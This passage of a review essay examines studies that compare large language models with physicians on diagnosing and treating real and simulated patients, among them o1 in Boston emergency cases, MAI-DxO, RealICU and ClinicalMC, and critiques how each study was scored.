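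| | Triage | After the emergency physician's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51 patients) | 72.4% (55) | 81.6% (62) |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42) | 61.8% (47) | 78.9% (60) |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38) | 52.6% (40) | 69.7% (53) |

The o1 model had its largest lead at triage, where it was right about nine more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. At admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two points but not at the third. Overall, o1 also did better than GPT-4o.

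With only 76 patients, o1's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 77% if it was right about 51 of them. The better physician's range is about 44% to 66%, which overlaps with o1's. However, everyone diagnosed the same patients, so the comparison is more precise than it looks from the separate ranges.

The graders did not know whether a doctor or a model had written each list. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. They gave the same quality score to only 496 of 911 lists (54%, with a kappa of 0.51, which is moderate agreement). Their disagreement makes each percentage less reliable, but it shouldn't favour o1, because the grading was blind.

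A bigger limitation is that both comparison doctors were specialists in internal medicine, although emergency physicians assess patients at the first two points. The comparison also used text alone. Brodeur and colleagues point out that clinicians normally use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient looks, and that models have been weaker with this kind of information. They call the experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff focus more on urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient than on diagnosis.

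HindAudit left open how much an emergency doctor's own conversation and examination add to the arrival record. In this experiment, the emergency physician's assessment raised o1's score by 5 points and the two doctors' scores by 7 and 3 points. These gains are well below the 14-point gap HindAudit found between the arrival record and a benchmark-style summary, which suggests that hindsight explains a good part of that gap. But the two studies graded answers differently, and o1's gain amounted to only four patients.

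An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), made a stronger claim. The 2026 article no longer uses the word "superhuman" in its title or text. The emergency experiment in the earlier version had 79 cases. o1 scored one to three points lower than in the 2026 article, but the doctors also scored slightly lower, so o1's lead barely changed.

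### What o1 did on written cases

The other five experiments used written cases and an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. The largest covered 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The model's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. When Brodeur and colleagues also counted lists with a very close or helpful diagnosis, the 78.3% rose to 97.9%.

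These cases are public, so the model may have learned the answers in training. It scored 79.8% on cases from before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few later cases to rule out that memorization had raised the earlier score.

Two physicians scored each participant's written reasoning on 20 teaching cases. The model earned a perfect score 78 times out of 80, compared with 28 out of 80 for attending physicians. It was not significantly better at listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which matters more for safety than a well-written explanation. On five cases about managing a patient, the model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

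On six cases that researchers have kept private to prevent memorisation, o1-preview's median score was 97%, GPT-4's was 92% and physicians using conventional resources scored 74%. With so few cases, none of the differences was statistically significant. In the last experiment, which asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4. Most of the doctors' scores in these experiments came from earlier studies, not from direct comparisons with the model.

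### MAI-DxO and the simulated patient

In all of these tests, somebody else had already decided which questions to ask the patient. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft let the model choose the questions. They turned 304 NEJM cases into SDBench, the simulated benchmark mentioned earlier.

A case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. The simulator, o4-mini, answers only what it is asked, and it invents a plausible result if the published case doesn't include the test. Another model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

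Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, uses a single language model to play the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth blocks expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the work for errors.

| | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
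|---|---|---|
| Physicians in the US and UK | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, using o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors came from o3, the model it runs on, rather than from the panel of five. At its cheaper setting, MAI-DxO was only about one point more accurate than o3 alone, but its estimated cost was 70% lower. At about the same cost as o3, it was seven points more accurate. The panel improved other models' accuracy more, by 11 points on average, so it may matter less as the underlying models improve.

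*Science* published the study with updated results in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article on a South Korean news site, MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 cases. Doctors scored 22% without reference material and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches, which closed almost a quarter of the gap. The article also reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were generalists, while hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams.

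The updated study also used data from US emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. This result is more relevant to Ruth because her illness is common.

### Why a simulated patient is easier to question

The NEJM chooses cases that are puzzling and were eventually solved, whereas many patients on a ward have ordinary illnesses and some leave without a firm diagnosis. A system that readily suggests rare diseases will do well on the 304 NEJM cases, but on a ward it could order a long series of tests for a patient with a simple infection. Its accuracy on the NEJM cases would not reveal this problem.

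The simulated patient also answers every question in clear clinical language. Ruth might forget a medicine, contradict what she told the nurse or fall asleep. Her blood pressure might drop while the doctor was deciding between tests, whereas a simulated patient never gets worse. Nori and colleagues count the price of tests but not the hours Ruth would spend waiting for them.

The results that o4-mini invents could reveal the diagnosis, because the model has access to it. A panel of physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. This agrees with HindAudit's finding on invented blood results. The researchers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden during development, partly to check for memorisation, since some of the models may have been trained on the older ones.

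The grading seems sound. Physicians and o3 agreed well when grading 112 final diagnoses, with kappas of 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the doctors' answers. In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought o3 had been too strict.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that none of this shows what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. 박 reports that the study has begun, while EconoTimes describes it as planned.

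### Listing the possibilities and naming the disease

Doctors need to list the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) before they have enough evidence to choose one. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested these steps separately and found that models were much worse at listing possible diagnoses than at choosing the final one. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each case moves from possible diagnoses to tests, the final diagnosis and treatment, with questions that require selecting every correct option.

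The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. They did best on the final diagnosis, when they already had the results. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, and that nobody should rely on them for unsupervised decisions.

The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. An answer failed unless it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability

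$$0.85^{10}\approx 0.20$$

so it fails 80% of such questions while making 85% of the individual judgments correctly. By the paper's measure of accuracy, which is more forgiving than its failure rate, the possible diagnoses were about 8 points harder than choosing tests and about 21 points harder than the final diagnosis. That is still a substantial weakness.

The failure rate also doesn't show why the models failed. A model fails if it lists only its top diagnosis, which is settling too early, but it also fails if it lists every correct diagnosis plus one that isn't in the answer key. This strict scoring helps explain why Rao and colleagues found that models were worst at the early stage, while Brodeur and colleagues found that o1 had its biggest lead there. Rao's test required a list identical to the answer key, whereas Brodeur's required only that the list include the true disease. Rao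 and colleagues also had no doctors for comparison, and doctors might fail most of these questions too.

The paper's main measure, PrIME-LLM, looks more informative than it is. It plots a model's accuracy on the five types of question, $r_1$ to $r_5$, as a five-sided shape and divides its area by that of a perfect model:

$$\text{PrIME-LLM}=\frac{r_1r_2+r_2r_3+r_3r_4+r_4r_5+r_5r_1}{5}$$

Rao and colleagues intended this measure to reward balanced performance and to separate models that have similar averages. But a model with 86% on every type scores 0.74, and one with the same average but 95% on four types and 50% on the fifth scores 0.73. The score is close to the square of the average, so it spreads the models out but barely reflects how balanced they are. Grok 4 scored highest at 0.78, equivalent to about 88% on every type.

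The researchers also switched off optional reasoning settings, so some of the models can probably do better. A single medical student graded each answer. The cases are public, which could have helped the models.

### Consecutive intensive care patients in Shenzhen

Real intensive care records are messier than teaching cases. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 184 consecutive eligible patients admitted to Peking University Shenzhen Hospital between April 2025 and March 2026. Three were general-purpose. The fourth, Qiyuan 3.0.1, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that the medical equipment company Mindray trained further on critical care material.

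The models received the data from the first 24 hours and then the record up to discharge, without the sections that stated a diagnosis. Three senior intensive care specialists, who could not see the models' answers, set the correct diagnosis for each stage. They agreed well with one another (kappa 0.82). The table shows how often each model's first diagnosis was correct.

| | First 24 hours | Full record | Full record, exact code only |
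|---|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 | 68.5% | 64.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.5% | 57.1% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.2% | 51.6% | 21.7% |

All four models scored slightly lower with the full record, although it described tissue samples, cultures and other confirming tests. None of the drops was statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models may struggle with large amounts of information spread over time, and cite Hager's finding that more information doesn't always help.

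But the correct answers changed too. The specialists set the early diagnosis from the first day's data alone, so the models only had to match expert opinion at that point. With the full record, the models had to match what the illness turned out to be. For Ruth, the correct early answer would be pancreatitis and the final one might be an infected bile duct. A model that said "pancreatitis" both times would be right the first time and wrong the second, without having got worse at reading records. The result shows that the models did not keep up with the specialists as the evidence grew, but it doesn't show that the extra evidence harmed them.

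Given the full record, Qiyuan correctly diagnosed 23 more patients than Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, so the extra training probably helped. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1, which had no such training, were not significantly worse than Qiyuan.

The last column excludes the answers that Zheng and colleagues accepted on meaning. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the reference in the international disease codes (ICD-10), down to the subcategory. If it was less specific but meant the same, two researchers decided whether to accept it. Answers accepted this way made up between 58% and 72% of each model's correct answers. The judgments were consistent (kappa 0.86) and sensible, since "acute respiratory failure" and "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" would lead a doctor to do much the same thing. Zheng and colleagues report that the models ranked the same under strict matching,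 but by their own counts Qwen3-32B moves from last place to second.

### Junior doctors in Hangzhou

*Performance evaluation of large language models* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with doctors, which the Shenzhen study did not do. It covered 154 patients admitted through a Hangzhou hospital's emergency department in early 2025. Five models and 15 junior emergency doctors, each with three to five years of experience, read the history, examination, test results and scan findings and named the main illness. Senior emergency physicians graded each answer as correct (2 points), partly correct (1) or wrong (0).

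The best model, DeepSeek-V3, had a headline accuracy of 90.0%, compared with 77.5% for the doctors. These figures appear to be shares of the available points, with half credit for partly correct answers. The gap was larger for fully correct answers, which DeepSeek-V3 gave in 83.1% of cases and the doctors in 61.5%.

The points also reveal how often the doctors were completely wrong. If $s$ is the share of partly correct answers, then

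$$0.775=0.615+\tfrac{s}{2}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=0.32$$

This leaves 6.5% of answers completely wrong. Gemini 2.0 was completely wrong in 12.3% of cases, even though it scored higher overall than the doctors. It was more often either right or far off than the doctors, who were often slightly off.

The models had an advantage because the researchers had rewritten the original records in a structured format. The doctors were juniors, and each handled only about ten cases. Still, these results from a hospital outside the US are evidence that 2024 and 2025 models could read a completed emergency record at least as well as junior doctors.

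### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Best or typical model | What counted as correct | Model's score | Doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM, all results given | Llama 2 family | One of four diseases, as recorded | 73% | 89% |
| Boston emergency patients at triage (Brodeur and colleagues) | o1 | True disease among five answers, judged by physicians | 67.1% | 50.0% and 55.3% |
| NEJM cases in SDBench | MAI-DxO | One open answer, judged by o3 | 83% | 22% to 36% |
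| Hangzhou (Wei and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3 | One open answer, judged by physicians | 83.1% | 61.5% |
| Shenzhen (Zheng and colleagues) | Qiyuan 3.0.1 | First answer, judged by researchers | 64.1% | – |
| IPDS | MAP | Up to three of 17 groups of billing codes | 78.1% | About 9 points lower |
| HindAudit, arrival record | Four small models | First choice among 50 recorded groups | 25.4% | – |

Doctors' scores range from 22% to 89% across the tests, so the tests differ greatly in difficulty, and a model's score means little without the doctors' score on the same cases. The results from Boston triage and HindAudit are the hardest to reconcile. Both use patients from Beth Israel Deaconess and information from about the time of arrival, yet o1 scored 67% in Boston triage and the four small models averaged 25% in HindAudit.

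Part of the gap arises because HindAudit's figure counts only the first diagnosis, while o1 could list five. On the NEJM cases, o1-preview's first diagnosis was correct 52% of the time, and its full list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time.

The studies also used different models, and HindAudit's four were small. In SDBench, where the cases and grading were the same for all models, o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o. Neither this figure nor the 26 points would apply exactly to other patients, but together they are more than enough to account for the 42-point gap between o1 and the small models. A newer model isn't enough by itself to ensure high accuracy. GPT-5.1, released about a year after o1, diagnosed only 59.2% of the Shenzhen patients correctly, giving one answer per patient in a sicker group.

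A model's score depends as much on the grading as on the model. If a model reads Ruth's file at ten o'clock and answers "acute pancreatitis" when the reference is "pancreatitis caused by a gallstone", a physician would probably accept the answer or call it very close. Exact matching would reject it because the two diagnoses have different codes. IPDS would accept it, along with any other digestive disease. In Shenzhen, GPT-5.1 scored 59.2% when its answers were judged by meaning and 16.8% when the same answers were matched by code.

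Recorded labels can also be wrong or impossible to work out from the available information, like the billed diagnoses that *EarlyDx* left out of its scoring. Expert graders can notice when a different answer is reasonable, but they can also be too generous, and they disagree with each other. The Boston graders disagreed on almost half of the lists.

The inputs differ in ways that partly offset each other. HindAudit's arrival record is a short list of facts, while o1 read the staff's original notes, which probably helped it. IPDS omits the main complaint but includes a history written after the diagnosis. In Hangzhou, the models had the test results and scan findings, so the hardest part of the work was already done.

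Nobody has yet run one current model through all of these tests, so we don't know exactly how much each cause contributes. The Boston result is the closest guide for a tool that gives an emergency physician five possibilities to consider, while the 17% to 26% from Shenzhen is closer for software that enters a single coded diagnosis in the record with nobody checking it.

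## Choosing treatments and next actions

Ruth's physician withheld antibiotics on her first evening, and by morning she needed them urgently. A reviewer who reads her whole file might say that antibiotics and drainage should have started overnight. A reviewer who reads only up to the request for a bed would probably approve of the decision, because nothing in the file yet pointed to an infection. Researchers who test a model's treatment advice have to decide which reviewer's judgment to count as correct.

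### Why treatment is harder to score than diagnosis

Diagnosis often has a single right answer, but treatment often doesn't, according to *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which reports a randomised trial. Doctors weigh risky options against each other, including doing nothing. They also consider the patient's wishes and the treatments available, and keep adjusting the plan as the patient responds, as *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* points out. *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* notes that it is sometimes very difficult to call a treatment decision "correct" or "best".

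The easiest way to grade a model's choices is to compare them with what the hospital did. *CliBench* (2024) uses the decisions recorded in patients' files as the correct answers, and gives this as a reason for not reporting a doctor's score for comparison. By that standard, the treating doctors would always be right. IPDS avoids the question of which treatment was correct, since its "treatment" is the team that looked after the patient.

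Patients' outcomes don't settle which treatment was best either, because a record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) tries to work around this problem statistically. Its LLM learns to propose the kinds of treatment that clinicians gave, and a second model, trained on patient outcomes, picks among the proposals. Because the method stays close to what clinicians already do, it provides little evidence about treatments they rarely tried.

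### Half-hour windows in intensive care

In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked five senior intensive care physicians to judge the actions recorded during 94 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, each from a different patient. The researchers divided the stays into half-hour windows, and the physicians labelled about ten windows per stay, knowing how the whole stay had gone. At least two physicians labelled each window independently. The researchers dropped the windows on which the physicians could not agree, leaving 930. Most of these were busy periods in which at least half of the recorded events were actions.

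The benchmark has four tasks:

- Patient status: is the patient improving, stable or deteriorating?
- Acute problems: what needs active management now?
- Recommended actions: what is likely to help within the next hour?
- Red flags: which actions would be dangerous for this patient?

The model receives only what was in the record up to the window. It completes the first three tasks, and a program checks its recommended actions against the physicians' red flags.

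The physicians also rated 2,196 actions that staff had taken, calling 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful. About one window in ten contained at least one potentially harmful action. If a benchmark treated every recorded action as correct, about one in 20 of the answers it rewarded would therefore be potentially harmful. It would also mark a model wrong for proposing something better than an acceptable action.

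RealICU's list of correct actions still depends partly on what staff did. It consists of the recorded actions that physicians rated best practice or acceptable, plus any the physicians added. A sensible recommendation counts as a miss if nobody took that action and no reviewer thought of it. The physicians agreed less about recommended actions (0.826, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about patient status (0.985), as one would expect if there are often several good treatments.

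### What the models scored

Shen and colleagues count a hit when at least one of the model's top five recommendations matches the physicians' list. The harmful recommendation rate (HRR) is the share of recommendations that match a red flag, averaged over the stays $S$:

$$\text{HRR}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{\text{flagged recommendations in stay }s}{\text{all recommendations in stay }s}$$

The researchers tested three models. In the simplest arrangement, each model read the whole record up to the window. In another, the researchers' own system, ICU-Evo, kept a structured memory for the model. The memory holds recent measurements, trends in vital signs, a log of critical events, a running summary of the stay and hypotheses about how the patient differs from the average one.

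| 930 windows | Status correct | Hit in top five | Harmful recommendation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full record | 29.8% | 25.9% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, structured memory | 45.9% | 67.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4, full record | 29.4% | 40.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4, structured memory | 31.2% | 67.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, full record | 22.5% | 32.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, structured memory | 25.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

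The status scores are low. Guessing at random among three options would give 33%, and a program that always answered "stable" would be right 63% of the time, more often than any model. The scores may be low partly because the prompt also let models answer "insufficient data", which was never the correct label. Shen and colleagues also report an F1 score averaged equally over the three labels, which is low for a program that always gives the same answer. Always answering "stable" would score about 0.26 on this measure, and the best result was 0.365, so the models could tell the three states apart a little.

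The same Gemini model did far better when the researchers gave it the entire stay, including what happened after the window, with an F1 score of 0.987 for status against the physicians' labels. Shen and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to put evidence together over time. That is plausible, though Gemini may also have improved because it could see what happened later. No physicians labeled the windows without hindsight, so it is unclear how much better than Gemini a doctor could have done with the same limited information.

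### One window from a brain haemorrhage

GPT-5.4 found many more useful actions with the structured memory, but its rate of harmful actions also rose. Shen and colleagues call this a trade-off between recall (covering the right actions) and safety. One of their examples shows that the same memory can both help and mislead the model.

A 55-year-old woman is on her eighth day in intensive care after a severe bleed around the brain. The pressure inside her skull has at times exceeded 40 mmHg. Her doctors have put in a drain, sedated her and given mannitol, a drug that draws water out of the brain by making the blood more concentrated. Her blood is now too concentrated, with a sodium level of 155 mEq/L (the normal maximum is about 145). The physicians therefore marked routine use of mannitol or concentrated saline as a red flag and reserved these treatments for a last resort. ICU-Evo made five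 recommendations.

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Urgent consultation with neurosurgery and neurocritical care | No match |
| Mannitol or concentrated saline if the pressure stays above 20–22 mmHg | Red flag |
| Noradrenaline to maintain blood flow to the brain | Match |
| A discussion of the goals of care | No match |
| Potassium and blood sugar checks every one to two hours | No match |

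The window counts as a hit, and one of its five recommendations (20%) counts as harmful. The harmful recommendation came from ICU-Evo's memory, which held the hypothesis that this patient's pressure spikes occurred despite every treatment and needed "aggressive, anticipatory" measures, including drugs of this kind. ICU-Evo had not kept the patient's rising sodium in memory, which was the reason to avoid those drugs.

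According to Shen and colleagues, the models typically recognise part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard set of treatments before ruling out reasons the patient shouldn't have them. Of the 394 harmful GPT-5.4 recommendations they sorted, 135 concerned blood pressure and circulation, 64 fluids and diuretics, 54 blood thinners, and 53 ventilation or sedation.

They also blame anchoring, which Srirag and colleagues described in triage. Qwen3's hit rate rose from 52.6% to 60.1% when they removed the stored hypotheses. But its harmful rate also rose slightly, and Gemini's hit rate fell, so this is weak evidence for anchoring.

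### How the automatic matching can go wrong

Software checked the models' recommendations for matches, and no physician read them. It used a smaller language model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, and declared a match if the similarity between two lists was at least 0.5. Shen and colleagues chose that threshold using 100 pairs of phrases, half of which an intensive care specialist had judged to match. At 0.5, the software found 92% of the true matches and declared no false ones.

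Fifty non-matching pairs are too few to detect occasional mistakes. With no errors in 50 attempts, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 6%. Each recommendation is compared with slightly more than one red flag on average, so false matches alone could add several percentage points to the harmful rate.

Similarity is also a poor guide to whether two phrases recommend the same thing. Another of the paper's examples is a patient with a heart defect that sends oxygen-poor blood around the body, whose normal blood oxygen is 85% to 93%. The physicians' red flag was raising it above 95%. ICU-Evo recommended continuing low-flow oxygen with a target of 88% to 92%, "avoiding over-oxygenation". The program marked this as harmful, although ICU-Evo had specifically warned against the danger the physicians flagged. The advice wasn't perfect, because the physicians also advised giving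 oxygen only if the level fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms.

Matching against the list of good actions also has problems. In that same window, the listed actions were drinking water and weighing the patient, which few doctors would put among their top five recommendations. For the woman with the brain haemorrhage, the program gave no credit for calling a neurosurgeon, although the physicians had listed an impending herniation (brain tissue being forced out of place) among her problems. The two good actions printed for her were temperature control and checking her respiratory secretions. Neither involves noradrenaline, so either the printed list is incomplete or the one match in the window was a mistake.

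### Harmful rates that don't add up

The 47.3% also conflicts with Shen and colleagues' results by disease. With structured memory, GPT-5.4's harmful rate was between 10.4% and 18.2% in the five largest disease groups, which contain 77 of the 94 patients. Even if every recommendation for the other 17 patients matched a red flag, the overall rate would be only about 30%.

The 47.3% may be closer to a rate per window than a rate per recommendation, though a clinician would still find that alarming. The 394 harmful recommendations equal 42% of the number of windows (930). If GPT-5.4 made about five recommendations per window, the harmful ones would be about 8.5% of the total.

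The Gemini figures have a similar problem. Gemini's hit rate with structured memory is given as 67.6%, identical to GPT-5.4's, but its rates in the five disease groups ranged from 45.1% to 59.5%, too low to produce that average, so the 67.6% may be a copying error. Removing any one of the five parts of the memory also lowered Gemini's harmful rate from 30.0% to between 8.7% and 9.9%. It is hard to see why five quite different parts would each be responsible for two-thirds of the harm.

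Shen and colleagues also ran the test on 11,862 windows from the same patients, which Gemini had labelled with hindsight. The trade-off almost disappeared in this larger set. GPT-5.4 had a hit rate of 57.5% and a harmful rate of 9.0% with structured memory, compared with 50.9% and 9.6% when it received the current window and the five most similar earlier ones. In the original 930 windows, Qwen3 also gained hits without an increase in harm.

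The examples show models recommending treatments that are dangerous for a particular patient, and the lowest rate of harm in any arrangement was 6.6%. The evidence that better coverage must bring more harm is much weaker. Each arrangement was run only once, on patients from one hospital.

### Surgery or catheter for a narrowed heart valve

In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) studied a treatment decision that has a written guideline and only two realistic options. Patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, can have the valve replaced by open surgery or through a catheter. At the German Heart Center of the Charité in Berlin, a team of cardiologists, surgeons, imaging specialists and anaesthetists chooses between them. For the 80 patients in the study, all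 from 2022, the team chose surgery for 24 and a catheter for 56.

Roeschl and colleagues gave nine LLMs the same patient cases, either as the original reports or as a short summary written by physicians, each with and without a summary of the European guideline. The original reports were two discharge letters and the findings from the heart scans and catheter examination, all in German.

When the models read the original reports, their agreement with the heart team (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding the guideline raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa to 0.40 but barely helped the others. With case summaries and the guideline, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.63, and the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models mostly had the knowledge to choose a treatment, but they could not reliably find the relevant facts in long reports.

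When given the original reports, the models scored low and strongly favored the catheter. A program that always recommended it would be right for 70% of the patients and have a kappa of 0. Google's PaLM 2 recommended a catheter for a 56-year-old man with a predicted surgical risk of 0.55%, on the grounds that his age and other illnesses made surgery too dangerous. When also given the guideline, it made up severe frailty and a previous heart operation to justify the same answer. GPT-4 correctly chose surgery based on a bulging aorta described in a scan report.

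The best models only matched a simple flowchart that the researchers had built from the guideline. The flowchart doesn't need an LLM, but someone has to enter the patient's details first. Roeschl and colleagues point out that extracting those details is usually the most laborious part of the job, so a model that needs a physician's summary saves little time. They suggest using LLMs to extract the details and fixed rules to make the decision, as Janiszewski and colleagues did in their telephone triage system.

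The summaries may also have made the task too easy. Physicians wrote them from a template with the same items as the heart team's form, so they contained the facts the team had used to decide and little else. The heart team's decisions are a better reference standard than most, since Roeschl and colleagues checked them and found no substantial departures from the guideline. But most of the models were old when the study came out, and most had been trained mainly on English text.

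Newer models seem to have the same weakness. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tests decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology using Chinese records from one hospital, and uses rules to determine the right answers. LLMs did well when they were given the relevant evidence directly. They were less accurate when they had to find it in the record of a visit or of the patient's whole history, and the drop grew as the evidence became longer and more complex. Agents that searched the record did better than models given access to it in other ways.

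### Picking the treatment that fits

Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) report much higher treatment scores in *EHRBench*, but on a very different task. They generated 960,067 questions from three sets of hospital records: MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and a private set from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They tested 31 models on a sample of the multiple-choice questions.

In a treatment question, the model reads about three events from a hospital stay and picks the treatment the patient was most likely to receive. In the paper's example, the patient has high blood sugar and a breathing tube through the neck, and the options are insulin, magnesium sulfate, ceftriaxone (an antibiotic) and furosemide (a diuretic).

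| Average or model | Treatment | Diagnosis | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 models | 69.3% | 55.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 80.5% | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 72.0% | 60.6% |

Guessing would score about 21%, since the questions have four, five or six options. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the Emory records, which no model is likely to have seen in training, so memorised records probably don't explain the results.

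Xie and colleagues built the questions by asking an LLM to link treatments to diagnoses in a patient's record. They kept a link only if a database of findings from medical papers supported it, then used the same database to remove any wrong option that might also treat one of the patient's conditions. This avoids questions with several right answers, but it leaves a test of whether a model knows which drug goes with which disease. They partly acknowledge this when they explain why treatment was the easiest of their tasks.

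Ruth's version might mention gallstones, high blood pressure and vomiting, and offer an anti-sickness drug alongside three drugs for unrelated conditions. Her doctors struggled to decide whether to give antibiotics before there was any sign of infection, and how long to wait before draining the duct. A question with one safe answer can't include decisions like these. More than a tenth of the treatment questions concern a group of bowel disorders that includes constipation, for which the usual treatment is rarely in doubt.

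The database also excludes some clinically plausible links. Xie and colleagues checked 225 of the links they had rejected, across all three tasks, and judged about 24% of them plausible. They accepted this loss to make the remaining answers more reliable, which is reasonable, but it makes the questions even closer to textbook cases.

Models usually do worse at treatment than at diagnosis when they have to write the recommendation themselves. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found low scores for clinical recommendations and cites earlier work with the same result.

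### Several rounds of treatment

A test with a single question per patient can't show whether a model would have changed Ruth's treatment overnight, as her doctors did. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows patients from admission to discharge. Its 5,804 English cases average 5.11 rounds of examination, assessment and treatment, and its 1,275 Chinese cases average 3.42. In the main test, the model receives the correct answers to all earlier steps before it plans the next one.

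The score for a treatment plan is the overlap between the items that the model lists, $M$, and those in the reference plan, $R$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

Suppose Ruth's reference plan has four items: fluids, pain relief, an anti-sickness drug and a surgeon's opinion. A model that lists all four plus eight others scores 4/12, or 33%, although it left nothing out.

| Overlap with the reference plan | First round | Later rounds |
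|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, English | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, English | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| Best model, Chinese | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| One medical student, English | 83.1% | 92.1% |
| One medical student, Chinese | 79.4% | 84.5% |

It isn't safe to conclude from these scores that the models were hopeless at planning treatment or that a student was excellent at it. Hou and colleagues also asked experienced doctors to rate the models' written answers on 50 cases in each language, covering both the reasoning behind the diagnosis and the treatment. The doctors gave DeepSeek-V3.2 9.0 out of 10 on the English cases, a rating it could hardly have earned if 95% of its treatment answers were wrong. The most likely explanation is that it proposed reasonable treatments that differed from the reference or went into more detail.

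The doctors' safety ratings aren't reliable, though. On the English cases, the doctors gave every model full marks for safety, including two that made no correct diagnoses in the main test.

The student's scores are suspiciously high. Leaving one item out of a five-item plan lowers the overlap to 80%, so to average 92%, the student must have reproduced most plans almost exactly. Two senior doctors writing plans independently would be unlikely to agree that closely. The student answered only 100 cases and may have worked under easier conditions than the models.

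The reference plans also came partly from an LLM, because the original records had no initial treatment plan. GPT-4o wrote one for each case from the diagnosis, test results and main complaint, and split the case into rounds. Medical students and clinicians then checked the results. Their approval means that a plan is acceptable, but other plans could have been acceptable too. The English cases came from published case reports, and Hou and colleagues excluded patients who died or did not improve, so models were not tested on patients whose treatment ultimately failed.

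In a second test, on 100 cases, the models had to work from their own earlier answers, and any mistake made all later steps in that case count as wrong. For Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B on the English cases, the average score over all tasks fell from 49.8% to 36.8%, and the overlap for later treatment plans fell from 6.3% to 2.9%. This rule is harsher than hospital practice, where a doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis can still correct it the next morning, as Ruth's doctor did. On the Chinese cases the averages rose slightly, which is odd under such a rule, but the 100 cases may have been easier than the full set.

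### Rating every option in advance

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) allows for several right answers by using expert ratings made before any model saw the case. It covers 100 cases in ten specialties and lists 4,249 actions that a physician might plausibly take, about 42 per case. Each action received three ratings, and the experts' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were close together 95.5% of the time. Where two actions were equally good, the answer key accepts either.

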